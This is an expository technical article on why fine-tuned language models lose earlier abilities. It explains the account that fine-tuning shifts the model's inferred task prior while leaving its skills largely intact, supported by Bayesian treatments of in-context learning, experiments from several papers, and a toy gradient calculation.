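# Implicit task inference as an explanation of forgetting in fine-tuned language models

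## What does it mean for a fine-tuned language model to forget?

A language model forgets when further training makes it worse at tasks it could do before. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in small neural networks in 1989, and it is usually called catastrophic forgetting. In current language models it tends to follow fine-tuning, in which developers take a model with broad abilities and train it further on examples of one kind of work. The model gets better at that work but often worse at other things. Researchers disagree about whether the lost ability is gone from the model or only no longer shows in its answers. According to the task-inference account, the model still has the ability but infers the wrong task.

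Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give a small, clear example of forgetting. They fine-tuned three chat models (Gemma-4-E4B-it, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy. Training reduced the average error over the four quantities from 35.3 to 16.4. But when "Hello, world!" replaces the meal description, the fine-tuned model gives a carbohydrate value for it. The original model, which Tang and colleagues call the parent, identifies the text as unrelated to food.

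Averaged over the three models, the share of non-food inputs that the model identified as non-food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. For meal descriptions in other languages, the share of answers in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. In both training and testing, the prompt included instructions to write the explanation in the language of the description, and to identify unrelated input as irrelevant and enter zeros, so missing instructions do not explain these drops. Presumably they happened because the training examples were all in English and all about meals, so neither instruction ever made a difference during training.

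The scores are rough because Tang and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases such as "contributes about", which the prompt gives as an example of style. They counted an answer containing such a phrase as English or, for non-food inputs, as an invented estimate. This method would miss an answer that invented a meal in different words. But the scores fall so much that a better measure would probably not change the conclusion.

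### Training and prompting

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) so that it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) traces the model's linguistic knowledge, its facts and the beginnings of its reasoning to this stage. A freshly pretrained model continues text and has no settled way of answering requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example prompts with the desired answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the simplest way to adapt a model to a chosen range of tasks. Developers often fine-tune a model more than once. The parent models in the nutrition experiment had already gone through a general round of instruction tuning, so some of what they later lost may itself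 have come from fine-tuning.

Prompting a model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and set out the terms for describing prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the case to solve. A few-shot prompt also contains several demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples; Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100. In-context learning means doing a task from such examples with no change to the weights. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many.

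A few dozen solved trivia questions are very unlikely to contain the facts needed to answer the next one, so most of the gain from including them presumably comes from showing the model what sort of answer to give. In line with this, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Brown and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The task-inference account of forgetting depends on recognition playing a large part.

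### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing a model on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, before and after fine-tuning. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on a sequence of text-generation tasks and tested it on four general benchmarks. Its average zero-shot score fell by 10.70 points, from 50.67. With five demonstrations in the prompt, its average fell by 16.26 points, from 56.32.

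An average can hide a good deal, since a model that forgets one American president and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count question by question, and call a question forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly after. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. With k options and accuracy a, they estimate the share of lucky hits as (1 − a)/(k − 1), so the forgetting to expect from chance is

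(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% "forgetting" between them, although neither knew anything to begin with.

After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low-to-moderate forgetting in commonly used training pipelines, across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Tang and colleagues report an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities, on a collection of models that includes 16 popular ones for mathematics and coding. Part of the gap may come from what the two groups tested. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in a fixed format, while many of Tang and colleagues' scores measure the form of an answer. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, Tang and colleagues checked only whether the answer contained the word for "answer" in the right language,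 and that rate fell from 90.6% to 50.2%. A model can fail this check even if it is still as good at arithmetic as before. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model solves a polynomial problem that the original model gets wrong, but fails the test because the user asked for only lowercase letters and the solution contains a capital R.

Even a wrong answer to a factual question may not mean that the model has forgotten the fact. Harmon and colleagues caution that their count may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. For instance, they noticed that a model with extra training on code may follow its response to a question about the US president with code, which sometimes contains the answer.

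### A remedy that leaves the fine-tuned weights alone

Tang and colleagues propose a workaround that needs no training. The fine-tuned model first answers the query. The parent model then receives the query and that answer, with fixed instructions to keep the answer unless it finds a definite error, and writes the final response. In the nutrition experiment, this brought acknowledgement of non-food inputs back to 98.0% and answers in the user's language back to 73.7%. The error on English meals was 18.4, close to the fine-tuned model's 16.4.

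This remedy is impressive, but it is not evidence that the old abilities survived fine-tuning, because the final response comes from the parent model, whose weights fine-tuning never changed. Even if fine-tuning had removed all French from the nutrition model, the parent would still take the English estimate and produce a reply in French, so the recovery would look the same.

In one control experiment that bears on the fine-tuned weights, Tang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model reread its own answer under the same instructions. It did slightly worse than before, acknowledging 17.9% of non-food inputs and answering in the user's language 1.3% of the time. This failure does not show that the model had lost the ability, because the text it reread was usually its own invented nutrition estimate, which was a very strong hint that the task was still nutrition.

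### One score, two factors

Suppose that every text belongs to some task, and let the task variable θ stand for the unobserved quantity that says which. The probability that a model gives a certain answer then splits up as follows:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ P(answer | prompt, θ) × P(θ | prompt)

The probability that the model gives an answer is a weighted average over the tasks that the prompt might belong to. For each task θ, the skill, P(answer | prompt, θ), is the probability of the answer if the task is θ. Its weight is the task posterior, P(θ | prompt), which is the probability that the model assigns to θ after reading the prompt. The task posterior depends on the evidence in the prompt and on the task prior, P(θ), which is the probability that the model assigns to θ before it reads anything.

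Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this split, with an integral in place of the sum, in a Bayesian model of in-context learning. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In their interpretation, the two demonstrations make it likely that the task is to name a nationality. The demonstrations contain no information about Curie, so the model must have learned her nationality in pretraining.

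The nutrition model's trouble with "Hello, world!" fits the same scheme. To simplify the arithmetic, we can assume that there are only two tasks, estimating nutrition and dealing with off-topic text, and that the model flags the input only when doing the second. The chance of a flag is then the chance that the model infers the second task multiplied by the chance that it flags the input when doing that task. The factors in this table are invented for illustration, but their products match the averages that Tang and colleagues measured.

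| | Task posterior for off-topic text | Skill: chance of a flag, given that task | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.998 | 0.990 | 98.8% |
| After, if only the task posterior moved | 0.228 | 0.990 | 22.6% |
| After, if only the skill moved | 0.998 | 0.226 | 22.6% |
| After, if both moved | 0.475 | 0.475 | 22.6% |

The score alone is not enough to tell the last three rows apart. The failure to answer in the user's language has the same two possible explanations. Tang and colleagues observed that, after the name of a food, the fine-tuned models assign a very high probability to the English word "contributes". The models may treat every prompt as an English nutrition query, in which case the word is a sensible choice. Or fine-tuning may have damaged their ability to write that kind of explanation in another language, even when the task is clear.

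The equation cannot settle the matter, because it is the law of total probability and holds for any definition of θ. If "answering Turkish queries in English" counts as a task, almost any change in behaviour becomes a change in the task posterior, and the claim that task inference causes forgetting loses its content. The tasks therefore have to be defined independently of the failure they are meant to explain.

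### Suppression and erasure

According to the task-inference account, fine-tuning lowers scores on old tasks mainly by changing the task posterior rather than the skill. After 40,000 meals in a row, the model would be inclined to treat the next input as a meal too. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this hypothesis in 2023. Jiang and colleagues, who credit them with it, reached a similar conclusion from their own experiments, that the mapping from the input to θ shifts while the learned task functions remain. Tang and colleagues also use Bayesian notation, but their proofs assume that forgetting leaves the fine-tuned model with a reduced set of domains, which is closer to saying that the model has lost something.

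A skill is suppressed when the model no longer shows it but its basis is still stored in the weights, and erased when that basis is gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, stress that a falling score does not establish erasure, since the information behind the old behaviour may persist in the model's internal representations. A suppressed skill might come back with a better prompt, whereas the model would have to relearn an erased one. The distinction also matters to developers who fine-tune a model to remove an unwanted behaviour because, as Luo and colleagues point out, suppressing the behaviour does not ensure that its basis is gone.

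Any failure that the task-inference account correctly explains is a case of suppression, but suppression can also happen in other ways. A model might identify the task correctly and represent everything it needs, yet still answer badly because fine-tuning changed the last steps that turn representations into words. In the equation, this would be a drop in skill, because the answer is worse even when the task is settled, but the information underlying the skill would still be intact. Finding the old information inside a fine-tuned model is therefore evidence against erasure, but it doesn't show whether task inference failed.

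## How can a language model infer a task from its prompt, and do real models do so?

The task-inference account of forgetting assumes that a language model has something like a task posterior. Developers only train the model to predict the next token and do not build in such a posterior. Xie and colleagues showed mathematically how task inference can arise from that training alone, in a simplified setting where they controlled how all the text was generated.

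### Documents with a hidden concept

In this world, every document has a hidden concept θ, which serves as the task variable. To produce a document, one draws a concept from the prior p(θ) and then runs the hidden Markov model for that concept. A hidden Markov model moves through a chain of unobserved states, emitting one token at each step, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The concept sets these probabilities, and therefore the typical order of a document's contents. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give the name, then the nationality, then the occupation.

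A reader sees the tokens but not θ, so the best prediction of the next token is again a weighted average, this time over concepts, with the task posterior as the weights. Suppose that half of all documents are biographies and half are physics texts, and that "German" follows "Albert Einstein was" 60% of the time in biographies but 5% of the time in physics texts (invented numbers). A reader who has just seen "Albert Einstein was German" should think a biography 12 times as likely as a physics text, and should expect a nationality after the next name. Ignoring this clue would make predictions worse, which training penalises. A model that predicts such documents perfectly must therefore give the same probabilities as a reader who infers the concept. This equivalence concerns only the model's outputs, so it doesn't establish whether the network stores anything like a posterior internally.

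### Why prompts are harder than documents

A few-shot prompt differs from a pretraining document. Xie and colleagues describe it as n demonstrations and a final query, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Each demonstration is k tokens long and ends with the answer, which is a single token. All the demonstrations share one concept, θ*, but each is generated independently. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would go on to his occupation, whereas the prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps make the prompt improbable under every concept, including the right one, and the standard theorems about posteriors converging on the true concept do not cover this case.

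What counts is how badly each concept explains the prompt compared with θ*. The posterior weight of a rival θ relative to θ* is

p(θ)/p(θ*) × exp(n × r_n(θ)), where r_n(θ) = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

If r_n converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. At r_n = −0.5, ten demonstrations multiply the weight by less than 0.01.

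Xie and colleagues proved that r_n does settle at a negative number if θ* is distinguishable from every rival, by which they mean

Σ_j KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the k tokens of a demonstration. KL_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions for token j under θ and those under θ*. The two error terms bound the effect of the unnatural starts and the delimiters. Longer demonstrations add to the left side without changing the right, so they make a concept easier to identify. The input tokens help identify it as well as the answer, because a list of names is already some evidence for a task about names.

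When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best answer for θ* as n goes to infinity. The condition does not involve the prior, so as long as the prior gives θ* some weight, enough demonstrations will overcome any bias against it. This supports the task-inference account, which needs demonstrations to be able to outweigh a prior that favours the wrong task. But the theorem does not specify how many demonstrations are enough. If some rivals are too similar to θ* for the condition to hold, the model may never settle on θ*, though Xie and colleagues showed under further assumptions that the resulting extra error falls roughly as 1/k.

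The proof also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of documents exactly, that θ* is one of the concepts in pretraining, and that no delimiter points strongly to one concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical analysis, points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### Experiments on synthetic text

To test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. It has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained two kinds of network on it: transformers, which current language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They tested each network on prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations,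 as the theory predicts.

This ability depends on the training data. Demonstrations stopped helping when the training data contained only one concept. They also didn't help when the training text had random transitions, even though that text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. When the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training, the network couldn't do the task with any number of demonstrations, so in GINC a prompt can identify a concept the network has already learned but can't add a new one.

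The networks fell well short of the ideal in some respects. With 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer reached 60.2% accuracy, a 12-layer one 81.2% and a 16-layer one 84.7%. The two larger transformers were equally good at predicting ordinary documents, so that skill does not determine how accurate a network is on prompts. Changing the order of the same four demonstrations also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In one version of the dataset, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues guess that the prompt's unnatural structure interferes with the network's predictions at first.

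### Retrieving a task and learning a task

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model recognises a task from its training or learns a new one from the prompt. Lin and Lee (2024) call these task retrieval and task learning in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. They found a setting where a single Bayesian calculation produces both.

Each of their tasks is a linear function. A demonstration is a pair (x, y) with y equal to w·x plus noise, and the task is to work out w and apply it to a new x. The tasks come in groups. Group m has a prior weight π_m and a centre w_m, and the tasks in the group scatter around the centre with variance σ_w². Each group also has its own typical inputs. In statistical terms the prior is a mixture of Gaussians, and after k demonstrations the posterior is a mixture of Gaussians too. If σ_y² is the variance of the label noise that the model expects, and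 δ = σ_w²/σ_y², we can write

A = I + δ Σ x_i x_iᵀ and b_m = w_m + δ Σ x_i y_i

with both sums running over the k demonstrations. The two updates are then

new centre of group m = A⁻¹ b_m

new weight of group m ∝ π_m × c_m^μ × exp(−[‖w_m‖² − b_mᵀ A⁻¹ b_m] / 2σ_w²)

The exponential measures how well the group explains the labels. The factor c_m^μ measures how typical the inputs are of the group. These inputs include the query's, so even a zero-shot prompt provides some evidence about the task. The model predicts by averaging the new centres, using the new weights, and applying the result to the query.

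An example with invented numbers illustrates the two updates. Suppose one-dimensional tasks fall into two groups, centred on slopes of +1 and −1, and the positive group has a prior weight of only 5%. Let σ_w² be 0.01 and σ_y² be 1, and let the inputs be equally typical of both groups. Every demonstration has x = 1 and y = 0.5, so the true slope is 0.5, far from both centres. After k demonstrations, the log odds of the positive group are log(0.05/0.95) + k/(1 + 0.01k).

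| Demonstrations | Weight of positive group | Centre of positive group | Predicted y at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 1.000 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.985 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.55 |

Three demonstrations almost cancel the prior odds of 19 to 1 against the positive group, and after ten the model is nearly certain that the task belongs to that group. Up to that point, nearly all the change comes from the weights on the groups, which is retrieval. The positive group's centre has moved only from 1 to 0.955, so the model is applying a known task that doesn't quite fit. Moving the centre towards the true slope, which is learning, takes hundreds more demonstrations. The balance between retrieval and learning depends on the numbers chosen, and learning would start sooner if tasks within a group varied more.

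From this pattern, Lin and Lee predicted that demonstrations with wrong answers would help real models at first, because they still indicate the right task, and then do harm once the model begins to learn the wrong answers. They tested GPT-4 on addition with demonstrations of a biased version, in which the answers differ from the true sums.

| Demonstrations | Error rate, judged by true addition | Error rate, judged by biased addition |
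|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

Giving GPT-4 two demonstrations with wrong sums more than halved its errors in addition. Wrong sums cannot have taught it to add, so it must already have had the skill and only needed to identify the task. I think this is about as clear as evidence gets that a prompt can retrieve an existing skill, although it comes from a single arithmetic task. By 16 demonstrations, however, GPT-4 was mostly following the biased rule in them.

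Min and colleagues had found that with up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, random labels work nearly as well as correct ones. Lin and Lee extended the experiment to models that accept longer prompts and found that error rates with random labels eventually rise as demonstrations are added.

The same calculation may explain why a few demonstrations sometimes lower a model's accuracy. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee proved that in their setting such a dip must occur under certain conditions, because the first demonstrations can retrieve the wrong task. For example, they gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of bananas. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead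 of translating the question. Nobody can compute GPT-3's task posterior directly, so the dip on LAMBADA could have another cause, such as the distracting structure that Xie and colleagues suspected.

### Models that go beyond their training tasks

These theories describe an ideal predictor whose prior matches its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, checked whether trained transformers really end up with that prior. They too used linear functions, in eight dimensions with up to 16 demonstrations, and drew a fixed set of M tasks for training. The ideal predictor for this training set considers only those M tasks and estimates

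w = Σ_i q_i w_i, with q_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²)

Here w_i is the i-th training task, σ² is the label noise, and the weight q_i depends on how well the task fits the demonstrations. A predictor that allows for every possible linear task would instead use ridge regression, w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy, where X and y hold the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. In Lin and Lee's terms, the ideal predictor for the training set is pure retrieval because it only changes weights, while ridge regression is pure learning because it only moves a centre.

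With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the retrieval formula, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved away from that formula and towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformer more examples of each training task. Below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), the extra examples moved it back towards the retrieval formula, as expected. Above the threshold, they moved it closer to ridge regression and made it better at new tasks.

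They call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the transformer did not minimise its own training loss. The retrieval formula would have given a lower loss, but the transformer learned a method that works on tasks outside the training set. A simple failure to remember the training tasks does not seem to explain this. The transformer still did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the retrieval formula, in which each remembered task was spread into a small cloud of the best possible size.

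The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, and stronger regularisation during training lowered it. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a corpus of natural language, so it is hard to say which side of such a threshold a commercial model would fall on.

The word "non-Bayesian" can mislead here, because ridge regression is also a Bayesian method. It is the correct calculation for someone whose prior covers all linear tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, built their reply on this fact. They describe the transformer as a mixture of a memorising predictor M, whose prior contains only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor G, whose prior covers the whole distribution that those tasks came from. After N steps of training on D tasks, the log odds of M against G are

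η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much better M fits the training data than G does. The ΔK term penalises M for its greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The model's output is a weighted average of the two predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M's and the rest on G's. Early in training the penalty outweighs M's better fit, so the transformer generalises. Later the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the transformer then loses its ability on new tasks. Training on more tasks makes M more complex, which delays this change.

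The formula has three free constants, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to checkpoints from 11 training runs and compared the predictions with the transformer's outputs, including at combinations of N and D not used for fitting. In linear regression the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The fit was similarly good for a classification task and a task of guessing the mix of balls in an urn. The formula also implies that the time until memorisation takes over should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and they found this growth in the urn task. In the same task they saw a slow drift towards memorisation even with very many tasks, which conflicts with the finding that transformers above the threshold only move further away from memorisation.

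They conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. With a free choice of prior, nearly any behaviour can be called Bayesian, so this answer could easily be empty. It has content here because a few constants predicted so many outputs. But the results come from small transformers with two clear candidate strategies, and the fits use sequences from the training tasks, so the formula has passed no comparable test on a general language model.

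### Does the model contradict itself?

A Bayesian can start from any prior but has to use it consistently. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for consistency without having to know the prior. Their test applies to exchangeable data, which means data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of patients in a drug trial. For such data, a Bayesian's predictions have the martingale property:

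P(Z_{n+1} = z | first n outcomes) = P(Z_{n+k} = z | first n outcomes), for every k

A Bayesian who has seen n patients must give the same forecast for the next patient as for any later one, so adding invented patients in between should not change the forecast on average.

Suppose that 5 of 8 patients have recovered and that we began with no opinion about the recovery rate. The standard Bayesian forecast for the ninth patient is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. If she recovers, the forecast for the tenth is 7/11, and if she doesn't, it is 6/11. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. A forecaster whose average moved to 0.7 would be changing its prediction based on imagined patients, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

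Falck and colleagues had several models, from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continue a series of random outcomes, and checked whether the continuations drifted more than a Bayesian's would. On strings of zeros and ones with 50 observed values, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described symptoms and diagnoses in words. In another test, they measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more data. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so more slowly than a Bayesian would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data.

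They conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. I think this is right for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but some of the failures are less serious than they look. They point out that small errors build up. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. More fundamentally, the test assumes the model treats the data as exchangeable. The ideal predictor in Xie and colleagues' world doesn't, because the order of tokens matters in a hidden Markov model. That predictor could therefore fail the martingale test even though it is perfectly Bayesian. A language model trained mostly on ordered text might fail it for the same reason.

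### Belief updating in larger models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Bayesian formula can predict what a language model does, which is a less strict test than checking for perfect consistency. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character, for example as a psychopath or as a person who believes that life has no meaning. They measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same character. Half the questions called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model could not consistently match the character by always answering "yes".

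For a concept c, such as the psychopath, and everything else, c′, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of c = log [p(c)/p(c′)] + log [p(prompt | c)/p(prompt | c′)]

The prior and the evidence add up. If each demonstration brings some evidence, the probability of answering in character should follow an S-shaped curve as demonstrations accumulate, changing little at first, then rising suddenly, then levelling off. Bigelow and colleagues found such curves. They also tested activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations in one layer. In their theory, steering changes the prior, so it should shift the whole curve and change how many demonstrations the model needs. They observed this shift too. Across five characters, their formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

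The evidence grew as N^(1−α), where N is the number of demonstrations and α is fitted to the data. For a Bayesian who treats the demonstrations as independent, it would grow in proportion to N. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the evidence would take four times as many demonstrations. So the model gives later demonstrations less weight than this Bayesian would, but the sum of prior and evidence still describes the model's behavior very well.

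This gives some support to the task-inference account, since post-training had suppressed several of these characters and demonstrations brought them back. But Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours they expected a model to pick up almost perfectly from 128 demonstrations. Answering in character also takes little skill, so we learn more from the experiment about how task evidence accumulates than about whether a difficult ability survives.

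Research from 2026 on how models revise their beliefs has mixed results. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether it can recover a posterior that the experimenters had worked out. They found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports more favourable results. In simulated trials, the beliefs of large models correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors. The remaining deviations were predictable, and they persisted even when the models were prompted to follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the correlation between a model's changes of belief and the correct Bayesian changes fell as strategic games went on. This was true both of the beliefs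 that the models stated and of those that the researchers read from the models' internal states.

These findings are compatible if models move their beliefs in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount, and do worse over long interactions. The findings also concern beliefs about a situation in the text, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Nobody has shown that models that are good at updating such beliefs are also good at inferring tasks. A model could be bad at weighing evidence about guilt and still be good at recognising a translation task, because next-token training rewards recognising the kind of text at nearly every step.

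### Which failures would matter for forgetting

The task-inference account assumes that evidence for a task raises the weight the model gives that task, that enough evidence can make up for a low prior, and that the model's skill at the task stays roughly the same while these task weights change. It does not assume that the model performs Bayesian inference perfectly.

Many of the reported failures are compatible with these requirements. If later demonstrations count for less than they should, recovering a skill takes more of them but remains possible. The drift that Falck and colleagues found arises when a model generates a long series and reads its own output, whereas a benchmark usually scores one answer to a fixed prompt. Poor updating in long games would matter much more for an agent that works for hours than for a prompt with five demonstrations. Sensitivity to order is a practical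 problem, because an experimenter who tries only one order might mistake a bad order for a lost skill, or a good one for a recovery.

The work on task diversity makes a fine-tuned model's recovery harder to interpret, although it does not count against task inference itself. If a transformer can learn new tasks from a prompt, a fine-tuned model that does well again after a few demonstrations may have relearned the task from them instead of retaining the old skill. Experimenters can guard against this by using few demonstrations, giving them wrong labels, or asking for something they do not contain, such as Marie Curie's nationality. They can also give the same prompt to a comparable model that never had the skill.

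A failure to recover is also ambiguous, because the skill could still be intact. With only a few demonstrations, the model can infer the wrong task even when more would lead it to the right one. If the task's prior has fallen almost to zero, the model may need more demonstrations than fit in the prompt.

Besides changing the model's prior, fine-tuning might change how it weighs evidence. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less consistent on strings of zeros and ones than the larger GPT-3 model, and suggested that instruction tuning may be the reason. If fine-tuning reduces the influence of demonstrations in general, the model could infer the wrong task even from a very clear prompt. This would still be a failure of task inference, but the account's most useful prediction, that demonstrations reliably correct such failures, would no longer hold.

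The most damaging result would be that task and skill cannot be separated. The weighted average over tasks separates them because it treats the skill as fixed. In Lin and Lee's calculation the skill is only approximately fixed, since every demonstration also moves the centre of each task group a little. In the numerical case above, the centre had moved by less than 5% after ten demonstrations but by a quarter after a hundred. It is therefore reasonable to attribute a recovered score to a change in the task posterior when prompts are short, but with very long prompts the demonstrations may have changed the skill as well.

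## How would fine-tuning hide a skill without changing it?

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the new examples, so fine-tuning could change the weights behind an old skill as well as the task prior. A toy model with only two tasks illustrates how the skill might still remain almost unchanged. The toy model is not a published result, and it relies on a strong assumption about how a network stores its skills.

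### A mixture of two tasks

Suppose that the model gives a text x the probability

p(x) = π_new × p_new(x) + π_old × p_old(x)

Here π_new and π_old are the task priors, and p_new(x) and p_old(x) are the probabilities of the text under each task. Δ is the log odds of the new task, log(π_new/π_old), so π_old = 1/(1 + e^Δ). Suppose also that Δ, the new skill and the old skill each have their own weights in the network.

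Training on new-task examples raises log p(x), and its slope with respect to Δ is

d log p(x)/dΔ = r_new(x) − π_new

The quantity r_new(x) = π_new × p_new(x)/p(x) is the new task's responsibility for the example, meaning the posterior probability that the example belongs to that task. For an example that clearly belongs to the new task, r_new(x) is close to 1, and gradient descent moves Δ at the rate

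dΔ/dτ = 1 − π_new = 1/(1 + e^Δ)

where τ is training time, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the two tasks start out equally likely, the solution is

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + τ

After a while e^Δ is much larger than Δ, so Δ grows roughly as the logarithm of τ and the old task's prior shrinks roughly as 1/τ.

| Prior of the old task | Δ | Training time τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
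| 0.1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 103 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,005 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,007 |

Each tenfold fall in the prior takes about ten times as much training. The prior keeps falling because a model that gives the new task a prior of 99.9% can still lower its loss a little by going to 99.99%. The part of the loss that depends on Δ is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is the logistic loss used to train classifiers. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that this loss has no finite minimum when a classifier can get every example right, so the classifier's weights keep growing throughout training.

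The old skill has a different fate. If φ_old stands for its weights, then

d log p(x)/dφ_old = r_old(x) × d log p_old(x)/dφ_old

so a new example trains the old skill only in proportion to r_old(x), the old task's responsibility for it. Suppose that every new example is ε times as probable under the old task as under the new one. Adding up r_old over the whole of training gives

total training of the old skill = ε/(1 − ε) × (Δ + 1 − e^(−Δ))

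With ε = 0.001, this total is only 0.008 by the time the old task's prior has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, while the new skill's total is about 1,000. The old skill barely changes, even though the model almost never uses it any more.

The protection depends on how different the tasks look. With ε = 0.5, the old skill receives 7.9 units of training before the prior reaches 0.001, about a thousand times as much as before. *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* describes a similar problem in a simulated learner that keeps a separate map for each context. When the contexts are hard to tell apart, the learner assigns observations to the wrong one, which distorts that context's map. The distortion persists over extended training.

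### What happens when tasks share weights

The result rests on the assumption that separate skills have separate weights. If both skills use a weight w, its gradient is

d log p(x)/dw = r_new(x) × d log p_new(x)/dw + r_old(x) × d log p_old(x)/dw

The second term is still tiny, but the first has a factor close to 1. Any change the first term makes to w also changes the old skill, so a low responsibility for the new data no longer protects that skill.

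In a simple example, each task is to output a number. The model outputs s + u_old in the old task and s + u_new in the new one, where s is a shared weight and the other two are private. All three start at 0. The right answer is 0 in the old task and 1 in the new one, and examples from the two tasks are easy to tell apart. Training on the new task raises s and u_new equally until they sum to 1, so each ends at 0.5. The model now outputs 0.5 in the old task, and no prompt can correct this, because the output is wrong even when the model identifies the task correctly.

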